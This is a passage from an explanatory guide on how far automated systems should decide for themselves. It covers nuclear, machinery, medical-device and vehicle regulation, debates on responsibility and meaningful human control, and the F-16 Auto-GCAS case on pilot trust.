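Part 53, the newer set of American reactor rules, also requires an applicant to describe what is automated. It allows each plant to have its own staffing plan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) published the final rule on 30 March, corrected errors in it, and put it into effect on 29 April. Applicants can still use the older routes, Parts 50 and 52 (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

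The applicant must submit a functional requirements analysis, which explains how the plant will satisfy each safety function, and a function allocation, which states what will carry it out. The eCFR text lists five possibilities: human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features and inherent safety characteristics. For example, to cool the fuel after a shutdown, an operator could start a pump, or a controller could start it automatically. Water could instead circulate by convection without a pump, which is a passive feature. An inherent characteristic is a physical property, such as that of fuel that weakens the chain reaction as it heats up.

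This is a better question than whether a person or a machine should do the task, because sometimes the safest design needs neither. For example, if convection can cool the fuel, the designer doesn't have to consider whether operators trust the pump controller.

The applicant must also supply a concept of operations that sets out the roles of staff and automation in normal running, emergencies and maintenance. eCFR's *Design requirements* adds that the allocation must be used in designing the plant, which should discourage companies from writing it to fit a finished control room. Whatever the allocation, licensed operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from where they are.

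The company that holds the licence is responsible to the regulator for both its operators and its software. Responsibility therefore stays with the company when software takes over a function from a person, whereas the British Act transfers it.

### Industrial machines and medical devices

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers mobile machines that travel and work without an operator's constant involvement, such as driverless tractors and warehouse vehicles. The manufacturer must determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and assess the risks within those limits. The instructions must describe where an autonomous machine is meant to travel and work, along with its danger zones.

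The regulation also restricts the design. An autonomous machine must work inside an enclosed zone with protective barriers or devices, be able to detect people and obstacles near it, or both. A driverless tractor that cannot detect a farm worker is therefore not allowed in an open field, regardless of its instructions. A remote supervisor, if there is one, may start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, but the supervisory controls may not allow general remote driving.

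For most machines, the manufacturer checks compliance itself and signs a declaration. An outside body must assess products on a short list of higher-risk types, including some safety components that use machine learning. A user who substantially modifies a machine in a way that affects its safety takes on the manufacturer's duties for that change. A farm that disables its tractor's obstacle detection to work faster may take on these duties.

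Many medical devices, by contrast, reach the United States market through clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which compares a new device with one already on sale. The applicant states the device's intended use, including the condition it treats and the patients it is for. The imaginary painkiller pump might be cleared to pause the drug for adults on a general ward.

A doctor who used the pump on a child would usually be acting lawfully, because American law lets doctors use a legally marketed device outside its cleared use, or "off-label". The manufacturer may not promote the pump for children without a new clearance. If a child were harmed, a court would probably first consider whether the doctor and the hospital had taken reasonable care, then the pump's design and warnings. The description restricts what the company may sell the pump for, but for the hospital it is more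 a warning than a prohibition. A hospital that wants a firm limit has to write one into its own specification.

| Regime | What the applicant writes down | Who accepts it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Each self-driving feature, its locations and circumstances, how it switches on and off, and whether it needs a user in charge | The transport secretary | Enacted; authorisation not yet possible |
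| US Part 53, reactors | How each safety function is met and what performs it; the roles of staff and automation | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | In force since 29 April 2026; optional |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Limits of the machine, intended use, foreseeable misuse, travel and working areas | Usually the manufacturer itself; an outside body for some products | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
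| US medical device clearance | Intended use, including the condition and the patients | The FDA | In force |

### Can developers draw the boundary to suit themselves?

Developers know their machines better than any official does, and they propose the limits on their use. A car company could choose a few easy roads, collect excellent safety figures there and sell the car as self-driving. Buyers would discover only later that it hands back control whenever traffic gets difficult. The company could also propose a limit as vague as "suitable roads" and argue about its meaning after a crash. Either approach would leave drivers with more of the risk than they expected.

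Under the British Act, the transport secretary specifies the locations and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself, whatever the developer asked for. The rules on transition demands should protect drivers from blame if the car issues a demand to take over only a second before impact. The marketing restrictions will reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles. If a vehicle stops meeting the self-driving test anywhere in its authorised area, the transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement.

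The draft principles also address flattering comparisons with human drivers. Under the tenth, any comparison should use comparable places and circumstances, and human drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The department cites research by Waymo, an American driverless-taxi company, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that these figures, from American cities, would apply to London's streets. Under the tenth principle, Waymo would need evidence from conditions much closer to London's. But the principles are still a draft, and much of the evidence will come from the companies seeking approval.

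Narrow limits are often a sound design choice and are a problem only when the buyer does not know how narrow they are. The notice given to the driver therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the technical wording, and reviewing it is a separate task from deciding how to write the operating conditions.

Reactor regulators examine the reasoning behind an applicant's description of what is automated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NUREG-0711, Rev. 3* guides the staff who review applicants' human-factors work, and lists functional requirements analysis and function allocation as one of twelve elements to examine. An applicant that gave operators only the tasks its software could not manage would have to defend that choice alongside its analyses of tasks, staffing and training. This kind of review takes time and specialists, which are easier to justify for a reactor than for a warehouse vehicle.

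When the FDA judges a device's intended use, it can consider the company's promotion and the device's design as well as the label. For example, an "adults only" label would give little protection to a pump maker that advertised in children's hospitals. If the FDA thinks people will probably use a device in some other, harmful way, it can require the label to warn about that use.

This objection applies most strongly to the EU machinery rules, since for most products the company that sets the limits also certifies that the machine is safe within them. The company's duty to consider foreseeable misuse helps, but an outsider may not read its assessment until after somebody has been hurt. A buyer with any bargaining power should ask to see the assessment before signing.

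## Decide which decisions ought to stay with a person

The law often leaves open whether a machine may make a decision. A care home, for example, may find no rule on whether a robot can choose when to lift a resident out of bed, so its managers have to judge whether it should. One argument for keeping such decisions with a person is that nobody could be held accountable for the machine's mistakes. Another is that some decisions wrong the people they affect simply because a machine makes them. The argument against is that people are harmed when a person does a job that a machine would do more safely.

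### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. As an argument for keeping decisions with people, it has four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew enough about what might happen.
2. A machine that learns from data can act in ways that its designers did not intend and its operators could neither predict nor stop.
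3. When such an act injures someone, there may be nobody who had both the control and the knowledge.
4. Somebody should be answerable for a serious injury, so people should keep the decisions that can cause one.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the loss of control with a driverless car. Its software might rate an object in one video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human viewer, it might rate the same object as 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign. The engineers did not intend this and may be unable to explain it afterwards.

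Matthias did not call for giving up such machines, because he thought that unrealistic. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using one kind, autonomous weapons, would be wrong. He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not have foreseen the attack, its commander did not order it, and punishing the machine would be pointless.

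But people can deserve blame for taking a risk even if they could not predict the outcome. Firing a rifle into a wood at dusk is reckless because the shooter does not know who is in there. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that using an unpredictable system may be negligent if its users can foresee that it could be dangerous. Burton and colleagues likewise hold that negligent ignorance is no excuse. A company that knows its car confuses pedestrians with road signs is to blame for selling it, regardless of what the car then does.

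This objection deals with reckless developers but not careful ones. Suppose a company tests its machine for years, a regulator approves it, and it still kills someone in a way nobody foresaw. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same is true when a well-tested drug has a rare fatal side effect, and few people conclude that doctors should stop prescribing drugs. The law can still make someone pay the victim's family, as Britain does with the insurers of automated vehicles.

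The gap is harder to accept when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, explain that a prosecutor of international crimes must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. Commanders, manufacturers and programmers could each point to their limited part in the decision, and all might escape conviction. The stakes are different in most civilian work, where the argument is better read as a reason to name, before the machine starts work, the person who accepts the remaining risk.

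### Machines that decide to kill

The dignity argument applies even if the machine never makes a mistake. It holds that people facing death at someone else's hands should at least be able to appeal to their attacker's humanity. Soldiers, for example, have sometimes held fire on an enemy who was bathing, although the law allowed them to shoot. A machine has no humanity to appeal to, so letting it decide rules out in advance any recognition of its victims' worth as human beings. On this view, a machine must not make the decision to kill, even if it picks only lawful targets.

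However, many existing weapons also give their targets no chance to appeal. An artillery crew twenty miles away, for example, never sees the people it kills. Defenders of the argument can reply that a person at least chose to attack those people in that place, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area makes much the same choice.

Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to aim more accurately than soldiers and, having no fear of death, to wait longer before firing. If they are right, insisting on a human decision would kill more civilians, whose dignity matters too. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this reasoning counts only the casualties on each battlefield. Autonomous weapons might also start an arms race, make governments readier to go to war, and speed up fighting beyond human reactions. Nobody can weigh these forecasts precisely against lives saved in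 a particular battle, but they mean that better aim would not settle whether a person should make the decision.

The principle, as Amoroso and Tamburrini state it, reserves for people every decision affecting someone's life, physical integrity or property. Taken literally, this would forbid a car from braking by itself. A narrower version, which reserves only decisions to sacrifice or deliberately harm someone, suits civilian work better. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, software can estimate each patient's chances, but a doctor should choose between them and be able to explain the choice to both families.

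### Blame for the nearest operator

Leaving a decision with a person can be unfair to them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in Elish's account the operator protects the technology and the company that made it.

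The reasoning starts with cases where automation takes over most of the work but the operator remains formally responsible for the result. When something goes wrong, investigators and the public look for a human mistake, and the operator is the closest human. The operator then gets more blame than their share of control justifies, and the system's designers get less.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to probation.

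But the driver had been watching a video on a phone, and US crash investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. Excusing operators whenever a machine is involved would give those with real control less reason to pay attention. Elish's warning is therefore best taken as being about how much blame operators should get. The driver deserved some, and so did a company that left one person to spend hours at a time watching a car that usually needed no help.

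The responsibility gap doesn't always justify adding a human approver. A company might add one so that somebody is answerable for the machine, but if that person has ten seconds to decide and no useful information, the company has only chosen in advance whom to blame.

### When a machine would do better

Amoroso and Tamburrini also raise the possibility of a moral duty to replace human operators when machines would protect people better, for example by reducing road deaths. The argument for this duty is that whoever runs a dangerous operation owes the people exposed to it the safest practicable method. If a machine performs a function more safely, leaving that function to a person causes injuries the machine would have prevented, and whoever makes that choice must be able to justify it to the people injured.

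Microsoft researchers published evidence about their diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* in October 2026, and the company announced that evidence in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system works through a case in steps, using a simulated panel of experts to decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and how to revise its theories as results arrive (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

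Researchers tested Microsoft's AI diagnostic system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for doctors who could not. At those rates, leaving 100 such cases to doctors with references would mean 47 fewer correct diagnoses than leaving them to the system. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

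*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the 21 doctors in an earlier version of the study had worked without textbooks or colleagues. The 2026 results partly address this objection, since doctors did better with references but still performed far worse than the AI.

Simulated cases leave other questions open. EconoTimes notes that the researchers compared the system with individual doctors rather than specialist teams, and did not measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients. Real patients may also be confused, unconscious or lying. Medical journals pick cases because they are puzzling, so they are little help in estimating how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

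Some evidence comes from outside simulations. In April 2026 *Science* published a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which an AI model diagnosed patients better than doctors did. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who got worse during treatment. The doctors suspected that the medication was failing. The model, which had scanned the patient's records, pointed to heart inflammation caused by lupus, an immune disease, which was correct.

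Microsoft plans to test its system next on patients in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel. Until such trials measure how well patients recover, the evidence that software can diagnose better than a generalist working alone will remain much stronger than the evidence that using it would benefit patients.

Diagnosis is also only part of the work. It belongs mostly to analysis, one of the four stages of automation, and a patient can accept a machine's diagnosis of cancer and still refuse surgery. The study therefore strongly supports automating the analysis, but offers much weaker support for letting a machine choose the treatment.

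Giving a doctor the last word on the diagnosis can lead to fewer correct diagnoses, even though it might seem a safe compromise. Suppose the system is right in 83 of 100 cases and a doctor overrules it in 20. If the system was right in 15 of those 20 and the doctor is right in the other five, the hospital ends up with 73 correct diagnoses, ten fewer than if it had relied on the system alone.

A veto helps when the person has information that the machine lacks. Burton and colleagues discuss software that recommends fluids and drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software works from recorded numbers, so it might recommend more fluid when any clinician at the bedside could see that the patient already had too much.

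Wood and Rebera argue more generally for human judgement, saying that people respond to a situation in ways that nobody can write down as rules, since otherwise programmers would already have put those rules into the machine. However, modern AI systems learn from examples and don't need written rules. Experienced doctors often cannot fully explain how they reach a diagnosis, yet software now does better than many of them on hard cases. Wood and Rebera's argument is more convincing for decisions that depend on what is right or what someone wants, where the machine may have no agreed answers to learn from.

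The reason for keeping a decision with a person also determines how long the restriction should last.

| Reason for keeping the decision | Would a better machine remove it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person does it better | Yes | Noticing that a patient has had too much fluid |
| Nobody has accepted the risk | No, but naming someone may | A company sells a learning machine and disclaims its mistakes |
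| The decision sacrifices someone or harms them deliberately | No | Choosing which patient gets the only ventilator |
| The decision depends on what the affected person wants | No, though a machine can ask | Whether to have a risky operation |

### Meaningful human control

Some decisions should stay with a person, but people often cannot carry out every step themselves, or would do it worse. Meaningful human control, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, is meant for such cases. The aim is to keep people in control of a machine, and morally responsible for it, even when nobody is operating it directly.

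The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises their own moral responsibility for those effects.

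Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to how a thermometer works. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not the humidity, so it tracks temperature. Likewise, a care robot tracks a resident's fear if it slows down when the resident is frightened, and it tracks the timetable if it speeds up whenever the morning shift is running late.

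Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A painkiller pump that pauses by itself could meet both if the nurse chose the rate that triggers the pause and understood the sensor. A pump that waits for approval could still fail the tracing condition if nurses pressed "yes" without knowing what the reading meant.

### Four properties, applied to a lifting robot

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. They consider all four necessary but do not claim they are sufficient. An imaginary care-home robot shows what each property would add to a specification. It lifts residents from bed to wheelchair in a sling, and a care worker starts each lift.

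The first property is an explicit moral operational design domain. An ordinary operational design domain lists the conditions in which a machine is designed to work, such as a flat floor and a resident weighing less than 120 kilograms. The moral version adds what the machine ought and ought not to do within those conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but should not. Similarly, the robot's specification should rule out lifting a resident who is shaking their head, or one who is undressed with the door open, even though the robot is able to do so.

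The care home could look for such limits using reflective equilibrium, a method that Burton and colleagues propose for designers. A mixed team judges difficult cases, compares those judgements with its principles and with what is technically possible, and revises whichever seems wrong until they fit together. For example, the team might start with the rule that the robot never lifts anyone who refuses, then consider a resident with dementia who refuses every morning and will get pressure sores from staying in bed. The team might keep the rule for the robot but have it call a care worker, who can talk to the resident and decide what to do.

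The second property is that people and machines have compatible models of the task and of each other. A driver and an automated car are in danger if each treats the other as in control. Similarly, a care worker might let go of a resident because they wrongly believe the sling has taken the weight. The specification should therefore require a clear signal of who or what is holding the resident. It should also list what the worker must know about the robot, including that it cannot recognise pain in someone who does not speak or move.

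The third property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A worker supervising three lifts in three rooms has the authority to stop each of them but can't watch them all. The specification could require the worker to stay in the room with a stop button and supervise one lift at a time. If the manager orders the worker to supervise three at once anyway, responsibility for an accident should move to the manager. Of the four properties, this one does the most to prevent the unfair blame that Elish describes.

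The fourth property is a link between what the machine does and the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. The physiotherapist who approves a resident's lifting plan should know at the time that they are answerable for it. After an injury, an investigator should be able to find out who approved the plan, who set the lifting speed and who released the software. The specification would name these people and require records of their decisions, but without the other three properties, those records would mostly make it easier to find someone to blame.

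| Property | Entry in the specification | What it adds for the lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Conditions; behaviour at the limit | No lift if the resident refuses or is exposed to view; the robot calls a worker |
| Compatible pictures of the task | The person's role | A signal showing who holds the weight; training on what the robot cannot detect |
| Matching ability and authority | Authority; the person's role | One worker in the room for each lift, with a stop button |
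| Links to responsible people | Evidence | Named approvers and a record of their decisions |

### Is the idea precise enough to test?

Critics have long complained that "meaningful human control" is too vague to use. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military technology, wrote in 2019 that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the circumstances in which people apply them. An engineer can measure whether a robot stops within half a second, but it is much less clear what measurement would show that control was not "meaningful".

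Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to make the idea usable in any field. The engineer first maps everyone who influences the machine, from those close to its operation, such as the user or a remote supervisor, to those further away, such as designers, trainers, regulators and the public. The engineer then works out how each can exert control, whether they know enough to do so, and how the machine and its users will improve after they start work. Calvert adds backup safeguards, which earlier theory had left out.

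For the lifting robot, the map would include the care worker, the physiotherapist, the manufacturer, the staff trainer and the care regulator. A designer who drew it might find that nobody has the job of reading the records of refused lifts and asking the manufacturer for changes. The designer could easily miss this by looking only at the robot and the worker.

The map helps more with tracing than with tracking. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture, and leaves each system's designers to define and check the human reasons the system should follow. Calvert and colleagues have developed a score for how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert, but methods of measuring such control are still being developed, and each tends to suit only one field.

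In 2019 the engineer Mary Cummings proposed certifying machines for tasks at which they outperform people, rather than relying on human control that may be weak in practice. This gives a clear pass mark, but engineers still lack established ways to prove that a machine outperforms people in changing conditions. Calvert replies that certification counts as meaningful human control, because the certifier is one of the responsible people whom the tracing condition requires. But if any competent official who signs a certificate can satisfy that condition, almost every approved machine will meet it, which strengthens the critics' complaint.

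Specification writers can avoid much of this problem by testing specific rules instead of the general idea. The care home could ask thirty volunteers to refuse a lift in different ways, such as speaking, shaking their head or pushing the sling away, and count how many refusals the robot misses. It could also ask care workers to list what the robot cannot detect, and time how quickly they stop a lift that goes wrong. The managers should set the pass marks before the tests begin, so that a disappointing result does not tempt them to lower the standard.

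Such tests cannot show whether the rules are right. Residents may want the robot to accept the first "no", while their families want it to ask again after ten minutes. Both wishes are human moral reasons, and neither tracking nor tracing provides a way to choose between them. The managers must make that choice, explain it to residents and families, and take responsibility for it by name.

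## Find out whether operators will use it, and turn their objections into requirements

An automated function can be lawful, morally acceptable and technically sound but still protect nobody because its operators have switched it off. Operators usually have reasons for doing this, and a specification writer who learns them before engineers settle the design can turn many of them into testable requirements. After delivery, the specification writer can do little except ask operators to leave the function on.

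The best-documented example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which takes control of a US Air Force F-16 fighter for a few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Fighter pilots are among the operators least likely to accept such a system. Its developers took thirty years to bring it into service, and much of their success came from measuring how late it had to act for pilots not to mind.

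### Trust that matches the machine

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that much later research builds on, defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does, and it may not match their trust. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot may still switch it on to free both hands for a map.

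Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review named two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Disuse is rejecting automation that would help, as when a ship's officer silences a working collision alarm. Misuse is relying on automation where it is unfit for the job, as when a driver reads email because the car has kept its lane for an hour. Approving a machine's proposals without checking them is also misuse.

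Trust calibration is the match between how far people rely on a machine and how reliable it is. Lee and See add that trust should rise and fall with the machine's ability in different situations. For example, a nurse might trust a painkiller pump equally with a still patient and a restless one whose sensor keeps slipping. That trust may be right on average, but too low for the still patient and too high for the restless one.

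Disuse is sometimes a sensible response to a bad alarm. If a fleet makes 100,000 flights a year and its ground warning sounds needlessly on one flight in a hundred, pilots will hear about 1,000 false warnings a year. If the pilot really is about to crash on two of the 100,000 flights, and the warning sounds both times, a pilot who hears it can be 99.8% sure that nothing is wrong. Telling pilots to trust the warning more would not change that figure.

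For the same reason, the designer should not simply maximize trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, the 2026 proposal that teams write down when their robots' autonomy rises and falls, aims for sufficient rather than maximal trust, meaning that people trust the robot enough to use it where it works but stay ready to doubt it elsewhere.

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, which are cheap to run but record only what people are willing to report. For a specification, it is more useful to observe how often operators switch the function off or override it, and whether they start taking risks because it is there.

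### Letting people adjust the machine

People also tend to abandon a machine after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018).

In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked in a maths test, and chose whether to base a bonus for accuracy on their own predictions or on a statistical model's. The researchers told them that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, only 32% chose it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to ten points, 76% chose it, and when they could change any ten of the 20 predictions, 73% did.

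A second experiment, with about 800 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's predictions. When they couldn't adjust them at all, 47% chose to use the model. About 70% chose it when they could adjust them by up to ten, five or even two points. People wanted some say in the result but hardly cared how much. They also predicted more accurately when they could make adjustments, because more of them used the model.

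Nobody's life depended on these predictions, and the participants were not professionals defending their own skill. A pilot two seconds from the ground has no time to adjust anything, but operators can often make similar small adjustments in advance. For example, a hospital could let nurses set the pump's trigger anywhere between eight and ten breaths a minute, after checking that every setting in that range is safe. The range should stay narrow because people's corrections can make a good machine perform worse, just as a doctor's veto can make a diagnosis less accurate.

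### Why warnings did not stop the crashes

In controlled flight into terrain, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be distracted, have lost track of which way is up, or have passed out in a hard turn that drained blood from the brain. *Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

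The Air Force tried several warning systems to prevent these crashes. Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* why they disappointed. Pilots turned the warnings off because so many were unnecessary. An unconscious pilot could not respond to a warning, and a disoriented one might misread it or pull the wrong way. A business case prepared for the Defense Department in 2005–06 found that numerous warning systems had not changed the rate of these crashes.

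By then, engineers had been working on an automatic alternative for two decades. The first version, begun in 1984, used a radar altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, and worked in only some of the conditions in which the aircraft could fly. In the early 1990s the developers added a digital map of the terrain so the software could also account for hills ahead. American money ran out in 1996, and Sweden joined the project and helped keep it going.

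In 2003 the US defense secretary ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A business case concluded that the fighter fleet could reach that goal only with an automatic system. The Defense Department provided $2.5 million to start a new programme, and the system entered service in 2014.

Technical problems account for only part of the delay. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues interviewed test pilots, who said some decision-makers believed these crashes weed out weak pilots. By that reasoning, only bad pilots would need a system that prevents them. Combat equipment also tended to get money before safety equipment, so supporters of Auto-GCAS promoted it as both.

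### Three requirements in order

Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on its terrain map, projects its path forward and compares that path with a profile of the ground nearby. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, so the pilot feels five times their normal weight. It returns control once the danger has passed. Auto-GCAS is an early example of a runtime monitor, a device that overrules a controller (here the pilot) about to break a limit.

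The developers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

Preventing crashes is the system's purpose but comes last in the order of priorities, so engineers may not prevent more crashes by making the system act so early that it interferes with normal flying. Pilots may switch off a system that interferes, and it then prevents no crashes. A design that stops 98% of crashes and stays on in every aircraft is better than one that stops every crash when it is on but that a tenth of pilots switch off. If crashes are spread evenly across the fleet, the second design stops only 90% of them.

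The top requirement also matters in practice, because replacing a warning with an automatic action adds risks that the warning didn't have. A system that can pull at 5 g can injure a pilot or overstress an aircraft, and it could cause the kind of death it was meant to prevent by pulling up into another aircraft.

### Flying at the ground to find the limit

Engineers need a number to design for the aim "do not impede", so the project ran flight tests in 1997 to find one. Pilots flew towards the ground under different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at the pull-up, so that the researchers could tell when someone had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

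Earlier work had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but these tests measured it by time and showed that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was both aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, as a frightened pilot would. A timely one starts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which an aggressive recovery would still clear the ground. The developers called this interval the nuisance budget.

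An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning must sound at least two seconds before the last moment to start recovering. But pilots regard any warning more than 1.5 seconds before that moment as a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a nuisance-free warning for this job, so the machine has to fly the recovery itself.

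Taking control away from the pilots was the only way to avoid annoying them, which is an unusual reason to automate.

### What has to fit into 188 metres

An F-16 flying at 250 metres a second in a 30-degree dive descends at 125 metres a second, so it loses about 188 metres in 1.5 seconds.

The recovery uses height as well. For a steady pull at constant speed, the height lost before the aircraft is level is

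(v² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)],

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the angle of the dive and n is the strength of the pull in g. With a speed of 250 metres a second, a 30-degree dive and a 5 g pull, the answer is about 210 metres. Ignoring the time needed to roll and build up the pull, the last possible moment is therefore at a height of 210 metres, and the earliest that pilots will accept is at about 398.

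The gap between those two heights has to cover all the system's errors. The map may show the ground too low, the navigation equipment may place the aircraft too high, and the aircraft may respond more slowly than the software's model predicts. The system allows for such errors by starting its recovery earlier. The allowances below are invented, but they show how quickly the gap is used up.

| Possible error | Height at 125 m/s | Time |
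|---|---|---|
| The map shows the ground too low | 40 m | 0.32 s |
| The navigation equipment places the aircraft too high | 25 m | 0.20 s |
| The aircraft rolls or pulls up late | 75 m | 0.60 s |
| Total | 140 m | 1.12 s |
| Left over | 48 m | 0.38 s |

With these allowances, the system starts its recovery 1.12 seconds before the calculated last moment. The aircraft just clears the ground if every error is as bad as the engineers feared, and clears it by 140 metres if there are no errors. Even then, the pilot doesn't think the recovery came early.

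A worse map could make the design unworkable. If the map error were 100 metres, the total would rise to 1.6 seconds. The engineers would have to either improve the map or allow less for errors and accept that some aircraft would hit the ground. They could not add a safety margin, because the second requirement outranks the third.

Measuring in time also keeps the system from acting too early in gentler descents. An aircraft descending at 20 metres a second takes more than nine seconds to lose 188 metres. A system that always acted 188 metres early would constantly interrupt low flying, and pilots would soon switch it off, as they had the warnings.

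The published accounts differ on what the 1.5 seconds means. Niedober and colleagues describe it as the maximum that all the errors combined may use, while Koltai and colleagues describe it as the point at which the system acts. An aircraft with better sensors could wait longer before pulling up under the first reading, but would still act at 1.5 seconds under the second. A specification should state whether such a number is a limit on the total error or the point at which the system acts.

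### Fifteen test pilots and fifteen engineers

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports surveys and interviews on whether 15 test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base in California trusted the system before it entered service. The pilots knew the system well, and the interviews lasted between 20 minutes and an hour.

The pilots came to accept the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. They had feared that it would interfere in combat, and accepted it much more readily once tests had eased that fear. Seeing it work in tests also helped persuade them. Its designers aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past crashes. The pilots liked the recovery maneuver because it was the one they had been trained to fly.

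Pilots disagreed more about the cockpit display. Two chevrons appear at the sides of the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, and move towards each other as the danger grows. When they meet, the aircraft pulls up. Pilots told the researchers that the chevrons helped them anticipate the system, and some valued the chance to pull up first. Others worried that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how low they could fly.

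Koltai and colleagues, who appear to describe the same 15 pilots, found that pilots who test new equipment during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test whether equipment suits operations typically wanted them on. Both groups had a good reason, so a designer could not choose the default simply by following the majority.

The researchers also asked the pilots how much automation they would accept on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. About two-thirds chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the person. Niedober and colleagues put the same question to 15 engineers on the project, and 80% chose level 7. When the engineers guessed what the pilots would choose, level 7 was again the most common answer, at 46%. The engineers and pilots worked closely together and respected one another, which probably helped their answers match.

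Eleven pilots marked on a graph how their trust in the system had changed. One axis showed trust and the other the system's capability, with a diagonal line where the two matched. Most began below the line and moved close to it with experience, but stayed slightly on the cautious side. Koltai and colleagues interpret this as healthy scepticism. However, the pilots estimated the capability themselves, so the graph cannot show whether their trust matched what the system could actually do. A pilot who greatly overrated the system and trusted it accordingly would also have been on the line.

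Some obstacles had little to do with engineering. Several pilots thought Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves. After an aircraft without Auto-GCAS crashed, others heard that the system did not work. Pilots were more willing to trust a new system if another pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did.

All this evidence comes from small groups of people who had helped to develop or test the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the answers too favourable. Interviews also cannot prove what caused the trust. The false-alarm finding is still fairly convincing, because pilots had already turned off equipment that interrupted them.

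### Pilots in service, and the lives saved

*Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons et al., 2016) later surveyed 142 ordinary F-16 pilots. It found that trust depended on the pilot's characteristics and the situation, as well as on what the pilot had learned about the system.

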